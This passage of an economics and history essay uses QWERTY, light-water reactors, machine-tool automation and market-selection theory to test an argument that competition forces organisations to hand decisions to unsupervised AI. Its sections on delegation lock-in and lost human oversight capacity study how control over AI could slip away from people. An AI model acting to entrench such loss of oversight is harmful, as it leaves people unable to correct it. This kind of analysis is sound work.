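The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that the result depends on what buyers know. If buyers can foresee the payoffs and expect a large market, they can adopt B from the start. If nobody can foresee the payoffs, calling B "superior" means little. If only a few people can foresee them, those people can profit by buying the rights to B, subsidising the first adopters and recovering the money from later ones. A landowner who expects a town to grow can do the same by offering cheap leases to the first firms.

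This is a good objection for technologies that somebody owns, but Arthur explicitly confined the model to technologies that nobody controls. Foresight also helps less than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest when a technology's value depends on how many others will use it. A buyer who expects everyone else to choose A does worse by choosing B alone, even if all the buyers know they would be better off if they all chose B. To get that result, they have to trust one another to choose B.

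### QWERTY and the typing trials

The standard keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in to an inferior technology. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years rearranging the keys of his writing machine, largely to stop its typebars from clashing. The bars struck the paper from below, so a typist noticed a jam only on lifting the carriage. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. The $125 machine sold slowly, and the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s.

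By then inventors had built typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters for over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to the spread of touch typing, which began on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and learning a layout was worth more if many offices used it. Because typists could not easily retrain and makers could change a keyboard cheaply, the makers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the skill to another firm.

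None of this shows that QWERTY was worse than the alternatives. David's evidence for that concerned the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining a typist on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They summarised the trials for a general audience in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*.

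| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak; 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group rose from 32 to 56 words a minute (75%) after 83 hours; QWERTY group rose 28% from 29 |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak; 10 of matched skill on QWERTY | Dvorak group needed over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
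| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | A group retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours |

The Navy trial is much weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Its report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would be roughly 50%, still less than the Dvorak group's, but the report did not explain how the Navy chose the typists in either group. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly conducted this one himself.

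The claim that employers recover the cost of retraining in ten days also fits poorly with David's own explanation, because an employer would then lose money only if the typist quit within those ten days. Reason puts the implied return at 2,200% a year, and it is hard to believe that every firm with a large typing pool would have turned that down.

Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran the 1956 trial for the agency that manages federal offices and supplies. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the agency decided to stay with QWERTY within months of announcing the experiment. Strong's study is the better designed of the two, though he may not have been neutral either. A message-board post, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which he already opposed buying Dvorak machines, but a forum is a poor source for a letter. A bigger limitation is that the trial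 tested people who had already learned QWERTY. This is the right test for an office deciding whether to switch, but it cannot show which layout a beginner should learn.

Popular histories say that QWERTY owed its success to one typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888, which Frank McGurrin won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found reports of many other contests from that period in *The New York Times*. In one, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute for five minutes. A few months later Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. They conclude that QWERTY's rivals had a fair chance and could not surpass it. But Osborne was faster, at least in that demonstration, so the contests fit equally well with a close race that QWERTY won because more people had learned it.

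More recent evidence also suggests that large mistakes are uncommon. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), ran laboratory markets to see whether participants would stay with an inferior product and found no case of it. However, a laboratory cannot easily reproduce years of practice on one keyboard. QWERTY and its rivals were probably nearly equal in quality, so early events helped decide which one won, but little was lost as a result.

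### What counts as a mistake?

Much of this dispute comes from using the term "path dependence" for claims of very different strength, so Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it in their 1995 article.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off. The direction clocks run is a plausible example. Arthur mentions that the clock made in 1433 for Florence cathedral ran anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550, and it is hard to see what anybody lost. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option that was feasible and still failed to take it.

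Only the third degree conflicts with the view that markets choose efficiently. David's claim about QWERTY was of this kind, since he wrote that competition had led the industry to "the wrong system" and that decentralised decisions had kept it there. The typing trials do not support his claim.

Liebowitz and Margolis define the third degree very strictly, though. They treat the cost of organising a joint switch like any other cost, so if a million users would all prefer another standard but cannot arrange to move together, staying put counts as efficient. That rule is sensible for an official deciding whether to intervene now, but it makes lock-in to an inferior technology nearly impossible by definition. They also judge outcomes by total wealth, which leaves out a loss of control or safety unless somebody puts a price on it.

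Railway gauges suggest a position between the two camps, in which lock-in can be a deliberate strategy as well as an accident. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more useful to a railway as more connecting lines adopt it. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, according to which railway builders lacked perfect foresight but understood that early adoption would encourage further adoption. Some of them tried to use this to lock in the gauge they preferred.

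### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the later dominance of light water largely to its early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines.

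Civilian nuclear power built directly on the Navy's lead. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, because that was the fastest way to build one, and the plant was running less than four years after construction began. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* links this haste to the Cold War, when the United States felt pressure to compete with the Soviet Union.

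Two manufacturers then sold 14 "turnkey" plants, delivered ready to operate at an agreed price, and lost heavily on them. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate what a nuclear plant would cost, and they ordered more without turnkey contracts. The companies placed most of their orders before anyone had real figures for building and running the earliest commercial plants. The study concludes that this is probably why competition did not distinguish between the manufacturers' designs.

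Light water's sponsors thus bore early losses to win adopters, roughly as Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a promising technology to do. But this favours the better technology only if the sponsors or the buyers can tell which one it is, and here the buyers mistook a subsidised price for an unsubsidised one.

The evidence that light water reactors had a head start is strong, but the evidence that they were worse than the alternatives, and by how much, is much weaker. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, goes further and states that light water's dominance blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. Those alternatives never had the same funding or operating experience, so their advantages remain partly hypothetical. Liebowitz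 and Margolis raise this objection to the similar claim that electric cars would have surpassed petrol cars with a century of equal investment, which nobody can prove or disprove.

A military organisation with its own needs and a large public budget made the choice, and civilian customers with different needs inherited it, so the head start was also not an accident in the sense of Arthur's model. Sociologists of technology found something similar in the bicycle, where the preferences of racing men strongly influenced what everyone else could buy. Rivalry between states hurried the choice but did not test the alternatives against one another.

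### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the chemical firm I. G. Farben, used the term "technological momentum" to describe how technologies become harder to change as they become established. People can shape a young system relatively easily. As it grows, it accumulates sunk costs, technical standards, trained staff and organisations that depend on it for their income, which make it harder to redirect. Constructivists are therefore mostly right about young technologies. Older ones behave more as determinists expect, although the resistance comes from people and their investments, not from an inner logic of machines.

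Sunk costs alone can keep an older technology in use. Suppose a factory's existing equipment costs 6 per unit to run, while a new plant would cost 3 per unit to run and 4 per unit to build, for a total of 7. The owner keeps the old equipment because 6 is less than 7. A newcomer would have to pay to build either design. If the old design costs 3 per unit to build, its total is 9, so the newcomer chooses the new one. Liebowitz and Margolis class this as harmless, since replacing the equipment early would be wasteful and the problem disappears when the old plant wears out.

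Hughes's idea also covers obstacles that do not wear out. Understanding Society applies it to light-water reactors and gives commercial, institutional and regulatory reasons for their persistence. Engineers train for the dominant design, regulators write rules around it, and its manufacturers can lobby to keep those rules. The buyers in Arthur's model only choose between two products, so the model probably understates how hard it is to displace an established technology whose beneficiaries have political influence.

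### An early handover of control

Path dependence weakens step 3 of the rivalry argument, the claim that no arrangement with human oversight competes as well as delegation. If supervised and unsupervised AI systems both improve with use, a gap between them today may partly reflect how much developers have worked on each. Establishing step 3 would require evidence that the gap would remain after comparable investment in both. The history of reactors suggests that such evidence may never appear if nearly everyone buys one kind before the two have been compared.

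The model also shows when this consolation fails. If delegation is worth 50 more than supervision to every organisation, and each adopter adds 1 to the value of the system it chooses, supervised systems last only if they begin more than 50 adopters ahead. Someone would have to create that lead on purpose. The US Navy used its own money to do this for light-water reactors, and a large public buyer such as an army or a health service could try to do the same for supervised AI.

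Once delegation has spread, the same mechanism makes it hard to reverse. In the worked case, each type prefers its own technology by 10. If A stands for delegation and leads by 60, a subsidy for supervised systems has to exceed 50 to win over an organisation that would naturally have preferred supervision, and 70 to win over one that would have preferred delegation. Each new adopter of A raises both figures by one. Arthur pointed out that by then small subsidies do nothing for an excluded technology, while large ones can swing the whole market towards it. Step 4 claims that nobody can change the rules of competition in time. Here "in time" has a fairly definite meaning, which is before lock-in, because a rule that would cost little then may cost a great deal afterwards.

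A government can sometimes make everyone switch at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967, although no driver could have gained by switching alone. But the Swedish government had authority over all the country's roads, and no government has comparable authority over rival states.

Delegation might also be harder to reverse than the choice of a keyboard. Offices stayed with QWERTY because their typists knew it, whereas an organisation that delegates its decisions may stop employing people who know how to make them. Liebowitz and Margolis are optimistic about markets because they expect people who see a better path to find a way to pay for the move. That requires people who can still judge the alternatives and act on that judgement, and an organisation that has delegated control may have none left.

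This is an inference from other technologies and may not hold for AI. A company that rents an AI system by the month, keeps its experienced staff and gains nothing from other companies' use of the same system could cancel the contract and return to its old methods. It would have constant returns in Arthur's sense and would not be locked in. Path dependence bears on how easily firms could reverse a decision to delegate, but it doesn't explain why they would delegate in the first place. How easily they could reverse it depends on what they give up when they delegate and on how much each firm's choice changes the payoff to the next.

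## Do employers automate to beat rivals or to control workers?

An employer may automate to keep rivals from undercutting the firm, or to give managers more power over workers. Either motive can lead to the same purchase, so it is hard to infer the motive from what a firm bought. The motive is easier to infer when managers could have automated the same job in two ways, one of which left more power with the workers. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, describes such a case in the American machine-tool industry, which makes the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal parts.

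### Two ways to automate a lathe

A machinist at a conventional lathe reads the blueprint, decides on the speed and order of the cuts, and guides the tool by hand. In the late 1940s, engineers were developing two ways to run such a machine from a tape.

In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced more copies of the part. In numerical control, a programmer in an office used the part's drawing to describe the cutting tool's path in numbers and put them on punched tape. Noble compares record-playback to later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns worked out on graph paper and punched into cards.

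Promoters of both methods wanted to save on skilled labour, since an unskilled operator could load and unload the machine once the tape existed. A manager at General Electric (GE) called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Record-playback inspired the novel *Player Piano* by Kurt Vonnegut, who worked as a GE publicist at the time and was alarmed by automation in general. Every new part needed a new tape. Under record-playback a machinist made it, which gave the machinists' union a good claim to the work, whereas numerical control moved the work to the office.

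GE demonstrated record-playback in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. The system reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-tracing machines then on sale. GE sold only one full system, and the buyer soon converted it to a form of numerical control.

### The Air Force as customer

Numerical control came out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was funded by the US Air Force and produced a working milling machine in 1952. In 1951, the Air Force's own monitor, Thomas Edwards, had tried to change the project's direction. He thought that numerical instructions suited machines that needed a hundred or fewer commands a minute, while the MIT machine needed 15,000. He argued that recording a movement directly would be cheaper because it did not require a high-speed computer.

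Edwards helped the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis win a contract for a record-playback machine to mill aircraft skins for Lockheed. But the Air Force had already invested in the MIT project and relied on MIT's digital computing for its new air defence system. After seeing the MIT machine, Giddings and Lewis decided instead to prepare the tapes from numerical data in an office, which removed the machinist from the process.

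Private buyers showed little interest. Jack Rosenberg, who designed a competing control system, recalled that MIT's work up to 1955 had not persuaded any aerospace company to risk its own money. The Air Force then created a market by ordering 63 numerically controlled machines and converting 42 older ones. It installed them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Rosenberg estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million.

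Contract rules later made the choice harder to avoid. The Air Force and the aircraft companies adopted a standard programming language called APT, which needed a large computer, and government contracts began to require it. A. S. Thomas sold a simpler language, NUFORM. In a 1974 comparison for the Army, programming the same parts took between a third and a half as long in NUFORM as in APT. Thomas still lost contracts despite bidding less, because he did not use APT. Competition selected APT under rules that the customer had set.

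Small firms were slow to adopt numerical control. In 1973 fewer than 1% of American machine tools had it. Shops with fewer than 100 employees made up 83% of the metalworking industry but owned only 22% of the numerically controlled machines. A federal programme offered small firms loans for up to 85% of the price, but made only 66 loans in three years. If rivalry had been forcing metalworking firms to adopt numerical control, most small firms should have felt more pressure to buy it than these figures suggest.

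### The reasons managers gave

GE lost a bitter national strike in early 1946, and Lemuel Boulware, who became a vice president, vowed that nothing like it would happen again. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, later explained why the company preferred numerical control to record-playback. Under record-playback, the machinist still decided the speeds, the number of cuts and the output. Numerical control gave those decisions to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had already asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because operators were limiting how many steel rolls they finished each day.

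GE's staff also remembered ordinary technical and commercial problems with record-playback. The equipment was unfinished, and manufacturing managers thought its 200 or so electronic tubes made it too complicated for a workshop. Errors in recording added to errors in playback. GE sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their existing designs obsolete. As a result, the small shops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it.

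These recollections are useful but imperfect evidence. Noble collected many of them some thirty years after the events, and important Air Force records had been destroyed before he began. The recollections establish that control was one of the reasons for GE's choice, but not that GE would have kept record-playback if its machinists had been more cooperative.

Ford provides stronger evidence because it compared costs. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in its tool and die shop at Dearborn, Michigan, devised a simple way for toolmakers to program numerically controlled machines themselves. He taught it in a few hours to two machinists who had never programmed, and they prepared tapes for three typical parts. The programming office then prepared tapes for the same parts with Ford's own computer language. The machinists took a quarter of the time the office did, at a fifth of the cost.

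The Dearborn shop used Kuhn's method for straight cuts for about a year and a half. Then the machinists' union, the United Auto Workers, asked in contract negotiations that its members keep the programming. Ford refused and returned the work to the office. Kuhn asked, "What does it matter who controls the programming if it's cheaper?"

The story comes mostly from Kuhn, who was defending his own invention, and the trial covered only three parts. He also blamed Ford's systems engineers, who had spent years on their programming language and had jobs and reputations to protect. Their motive differed from management's interest in controlling the toolmakers, although both groups favoured the same method. Ford may also have expected a union in charge of programming to win higher wages later, which would have reduced the savings from the cheaper method. Even so, competition from rivals did not force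 Ford to pay five times as much for a tape.

### What record-playback could not do

Noble's book had a polarised reception, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. The usual engineering explanation of numerical control hardly mentions workers. According to East Tennessee State University's *Numerical Control Programming*, jet engines made combat aircraft faster, the extra speed put more stress on the structure, and structural parts became more complex and expensive to machine.

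This is a serious objection, because record-playback could reproduce only movements that a machinist or a template had made first. The Air Force wanted machines that moved along five axes at once, which was more than an operator could manage by hand. Even machinists who owned their factory would probably have chosen numerical control for parts that required such movements.

Most metalworking was simpler than aerospace work. Noble estimates that machinists could perform over 90% of it, and the engineer David Gossard thought that about 80% of numerically controlled work outside aerospace needed no more than two axes and a limited third. Record-playback might have served those shops well, but nobody can be sure because it never received investment comparable to numerical control's. The alternatives to light-water reactors are hard to judge for the same reason. Some versions of record-playback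 failed for reasons unrelated to controlling workers. At the Gisholt company, for instance, the inventor died, the industry went into a slump, and a competitor bought the firm.

Industrial robots show that managers don't always reject machines that workers can program. The first commercial robots, called Unimates, used record-playback, in which a worker guided the arm through a job such as spot welding and the robot repeated the motion. Some managers complained that workers would set a slow pace, but companies bought the robots anyway. A robot arm's movements were much harder to describe mathematically than a lathe's, and numerical control would have cost far too much. Managers therefore seem to have been willing to pay only so much for control.

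### Cheaper machines from Japan

If American toolmakers were selling an unnecessarily expensive design, a competitor should have been able to take their customers, and Japanese firms did. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) explain how in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*. American machines used sensors to check the position of the cutting edge. Japanese firms left out the sensors and assumed the tool had moved as instructed. Their machines were much cheaper and suited most work, though at first they were not accurate enough for aircraft. From the mid-1970s, microprocessors reduced costs further, and numerical control became computer numerical control (CNC). Japan overtook the United States in CNC lathes in 1975 and had more than 60% of the world market by 1981, when the United States had about 10%.

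Competition took around two decades from the Air Force's big orders to bring down the price of numerical control, and this delay matters for judging how strictly markets penalize costly choices. In the meantime, the government often reimbursed aircraft companies for their costs and added a profit, so an expensive machine did them little harm. Competition was also not the only cause of the correction, since Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported the country's toolmakers. The Japanese machines that won also ran from numerical programs, so competition corrected the price without reviving record-playback.

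It is less clear whether cheaper machines gave control back to machinists. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a toolmaking firm, replied to the journalist James Fallows's review of Noble's book. Kuttner wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He said he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, who now also planned how to cut the part. He admitted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said they owned less than a tenth of the machines.

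Fallows doubted those proportions, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. But these plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so numerically controlled machines were no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. The smaller plants' share of numerically controlled machines had risen from about 22% to about 40% in ten years. Kuttner exaggerated, but he was right that small shops had come to want the technology.

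The plant-level studies that Boustan and colleagues review also found different effects on skill. In one, machine shops that adopted CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. In another, firms with CNC required more skill from newly hired operators. So a factory that bought a CNC machine still had to decide who would program it, and some sellers promoted control by management. A 1982 advertisement that Noble reproduces offered a "Management-Run" grinding machine.

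Boustan and colleagues found that industries more exposed to CNC between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and employed fewer production workers. Employers that bought CNC machines in those decades could therefore have had good commercial reasons. This doesn't show that employers had such reasons in the 1950s, when the machines cost far more and often stood idle. The job losses fell mainly on non-union workers, either because unionised firms adopted CNC more slowly or because they cut staff more gradually. If the first explanation is right, workers' bargaining power delayed a technology that raised productivity, and the unionised firms survived long enough for the delay to matter.

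### A machine to break a union

Langdon Winner, the critic of SCOT, gave a more extreme example in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980). In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who made farm machinery in Chicago, was fighting the union of the skilled workers who prepared moulds for iron castings. He spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The castings were worse and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

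Winner took the case from the historian Robert Ozanne, who found that McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men". This is direct evidence of a motive, but weaker evidence that he knowingly chose a worse process. The machines were new and largely untested, and he may have hoped they would also save money.

Breaking a union can also be profitable. If a firm loses $100,000 a year for three years on bad machines and then saves $50,000 a year because its workers can no longer bargain together, it recovers the loss in six more years. The owner might consider the machines a good investment, even though an accountant who looked only at the foundry's costs would call the purchase irrational. The case shows that an employer will accept higher production costs to gain power over workers, but it doesn't show whether he wanted that power for its own sake or for the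 money.

Later critics of the essay have focused on its more famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses built over parkways on Long Island, supposedly to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), pointed out that buses were not allowed on the parkways anyway. His correction does not affect the McCormick story, which rests on separate evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about short, memorable cases that later writers repeat without checking the records.

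### Efficiency and discipline in the first factories

Economic historians have had much the same argument about the factory. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that early factory owners succeeded mainly because they could discipline their workers. Weavers at home decided how many hours to work, while those in a factory had to accept the owner's hours or have no job.

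Marglin's argument depends on a strict definition of efficiency, by which a method is more efficient only if it yields more output from the same inputs. Suppose a weaver makes 40 yards of cloth in a 40-hour week at home, and 60 yards in a 60-hour week at a factory for the same weekly pay. Output per hour has not changed, so the factory is no more efficient by this definition. But the labour cost of each yard has fallen by a third, and the factory owner can undercut anyone who still buys from weavers at home.

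Marglin made a similar point about Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker performed one small step. A worker could avoid wasting time between tasks by drawing wire all day, cutting it the next day and so on, without specialising for life. He thought employers preferred lifelong specialisation because workers who knew only one step could not sell pins on their own.

The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986). He argued that dividing the work saved money, partly because employers could hire cheaper people for the easier steps. He also argued that workshops of hand workers had generally struggled to compete with people working at home, and that factories prevailed when powered machinery made them cheaper. The timing in cotton spinning supports Landes, since the large mills grew up around water and steam power. But once machines had brought workers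 under one roof, owners could also profit from discipline, so his explanation does not rule out Marglin's.

A competitive determinist can accept either account, because both explain how factory owners undercut other producers. The accounts differ on what gave the owners their advantage. If Marglin is right, factories could displace other producers without making a society any better at producing cloth. Likewise, an AI system could spread through competition without improving production if it raises profits only by weakening employees' bargaining position.

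### Who chooses the direction of automation?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from this kind of history that societies can develop technology in many directions, and that powerful people, or those who can persuade them, usually choose which one. These people often favour machines that replace workers over machines that make workers more useful, even if the gain in productivity is small. Unions, laws and public research funding can change the choice.

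Small gains matter in their argument because automation removes workers from a task but can also, by lowering costs, increase the demand for workers elsewhere. If a machine does a $20 task for $19, the worker loses the whole task while the economy gains a dollar. If it does the task for $2, there is $18 left to spend on other things that people make. Boustan and colleagues place CNC between factory electrification, which increased employment, and industrial robots in the United States, which reduced it.

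In a review of the book, the economics writer Noah Smith objected that people can't reliably predict which technologies will replace workers and which will help them. The history of machine tools partly supports him. The MIT engineers expected numerical control to need little skill from operators, but the machinists Kuttner described later used it to do more of the planning themselves. Winner's Daedalus essay gives a similar example, a tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the developers had not intended to concentrate the industry, but the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

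Smith's objection applies better to a government planning decades of research than to an employer choosing between technologies. Ford did not need to forecast the future of manufacturing to know which of its two programming methods would leave the work with toolmakers.

### Delegation without a rival

Managers could want to replace employees with AI because employees can organise, refuse an instruction, report misconduct or leave for another job. Kulveit and colleagues made the same point about governments and their officials. An employer with no competitors could still want to automate for these reasons.

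Managers who automate to control workers do not necessarily want to hand control to the machines, though. The managers in Noble's history took decisions away from machinists so that they could make the decisions themselves. A manager who values control has a similar reason to keep a veto over an AI system. But if the employees who lost their jobs were the only people able to notice a bad decision, the manager would not know when to use the veto. Managers who adopted numerical control met an early version of this problem when they found that the machines depended heavily on the skill and cooperation of the operators they had hoped to do without.

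The rivalry argument leaves this motive out. As before, *d* is the return from delegating and *h* the return to the best supervised rival. Let *b* be the value that managers place on being free of employees who can resist them, apart from any effect on profit. They will then prefer to delegate whenever

d + b > h.

If *d* is 97, *h* is 100 and *b* is 5, they delegate even though this leaves the organisation 3 worse off. The organisation survives if it can bear a shortfall of 10. Weak competition protects a firm that dismisses its supervisors at a loss just as it protects a holdout that keeps them.

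This makes adoption weaker evidence for step 1, the claim that delegation brings an advantage, because firms may delegate for reasons unrelated to beating a rival. It also limits what a government would achieve by disproving step 4, the claim that nobody can change the rules of competition in time. An agreement between rivals to slow down would reduce the pressure to delegate but leave *b* unchanged. Ford's managers were under no competitive pressure to take programming away from the toolmakers, and they would have had the same reason to do it even if every other car company had promised not to.

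## How strictly do markets punish firms that hold back?

A firm can pay extra to control its workers, or to keep people in charge of its AI systems, only while it earns enough to stay in business. According to step 2 of the rivalry argument, rivals leave it very little room for such choices. Economists have a version of this claim, in which competition removes any firm that fails to maximise its profits.

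### The argument from selection

By the 1940s economists were arguing over whether firms maximise profit, because businessmen who answered surveys seldom described the calculations in the textbooks. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could make good predictions even if nobody did those calculations, since only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners were thinking.

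He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them planned anything. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will soon be there instead, though no driver will have changed route.

Alchian applied this to wages. When wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, even if every businessman says he has not changed his workforce. The average share of decisions left to AI could rise in the same way, without any manager changing their mind, if firms that delegate more outlast the others.

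Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a 1953 essay on method. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry of every shot. Friedman argued that a business prospers and expands when it happens to behave as a well-informed profit maximiser would, and loses resources when it does not. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation.

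Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman. He wrote that a firm can survive without maximizing profits, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A firm that keeps a costly human review is therefore in danger on Friedman's view as soon as a cheaper method exists, but on Alchian's view only once a competitor uses that method well enough to take its customers.

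Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again, yet about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that has lasted a century may also have been lucky.

### What selection needs

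The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in a dissertation he finished in 1964, using simple models of an industry in which some firms grow and others shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) describes Winter's work as an attempt to find the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers.

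Market selection can favour a way of doing business only if the firms that grow keep doing business that way. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from "random chance", but a firm that makes the best choice by chance one year will grow and may then make a bad choice with more money.

For selection to favour profitable firms, they also have to turn their profits into growth. Suppose one firm earns 12% a year on its capital and reinvests half of it, while another earns 8% and reinvests everything. The first grows by 6% a year and the second by 8%, so the less profitable firm will eventually be the larger one. Blume and Easley point out that selection cannot produce a profit-maximising firm if the industry has none to begin with.

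When a firm's earnings vary randomly, the policy that gives it the best chance of surviving is different from the policy that pays its owners the most on average. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied such firms in a 1999 paper, which Blume and Easley summarise. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, and a long enough run of losses will exhaust that reserve.

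Prices also change as some firms grow and others shrink, and this can change which firms are most profitable. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley showed that an industry may therefore never reach a stable state, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

These objections do not all favour holdouts. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can improve its relative chances by harming its rivals more than itself. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one cuts its prices until it earns 8 and its rival earns 5. It is no longer maximising profit, but it is now more likely than its rival to survive. A firm could likewise delegate to AI at a loss and still outlast competitors that kept human supervision, if the move hurt them more.

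Selection can even work against skill. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the best results over time come more from luck than from skill.

In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) calls the selection claim a "crutch" for standard economic theory. He accepts that competition is powerful, and in 1982 he and Richard Nelson built a theory of economic change on it. In their theory, firms follow routines that managers seldom recalculate. These routines last long enough for selection to act on them, but they also make it hard for a firm to copy a better method quickly. Researchers therefore have to measure how strict competition is in a given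 industry, and the result will depend heavily on how fast the better firms grow.

### How long can a holdout last?

Let *g* be the difference in yearly growth between firms that delegate and firms that do not. If it stays constant, the delegating firms double in size relative to the others in about

ln 2 / g

years. An advantage of 2 percentage points takes about 35 years to do this, and an advantage of 50 points takes about 1.4 years. The same arithmetic gives the time that a small group of delegating firms would need to go from 1% of a market to half of it.

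| Growth advantage per year | Relative size doubles in | From 1% to 50% of the market in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 35 years | 230 years |
| 10 points | 7 years | 46 years |
| 50 points | 1.4 years | 9 years |

If its rivals grow 2 percentage points faster each year, a firm that holds back has decades to copy them or find customers who prefer its way of working. It may even keep growing during that time. If its rivals grow by 5% a year and it grows by 3%, its sales double in about 23 years, although it falls steadily behind them.

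Growth rates can also make a holdout look safer than it is. A supermarket that keeps two cents of every dollar of sales as profit will lose money if competitors force its prices down by 3%, however slowly it had been losing market share. The shortfall *s* that a supervised firm can bear depends on its profit margin, its debts and its owners' patience, as well as on how fast its rivals expand.

Some industries change very slowly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison simulated competition between organisations, using values that matched earlier field studies. The simulated populations took a very long time to stabilise, and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained a good foothold early. American toolmakers sold expensive machine controls for around two decades before cheaper Japanese machines took much of their market.

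### Inefficient plants and badly managed firms

Competition does not quickly remove inefficient producers. If it did, plants that make the same product would all be about equally productive. Syverson (2012) reports in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, such as saw-blade making, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets on average 1.92 times as much output as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. He notes that many studies have found large differences that persist.

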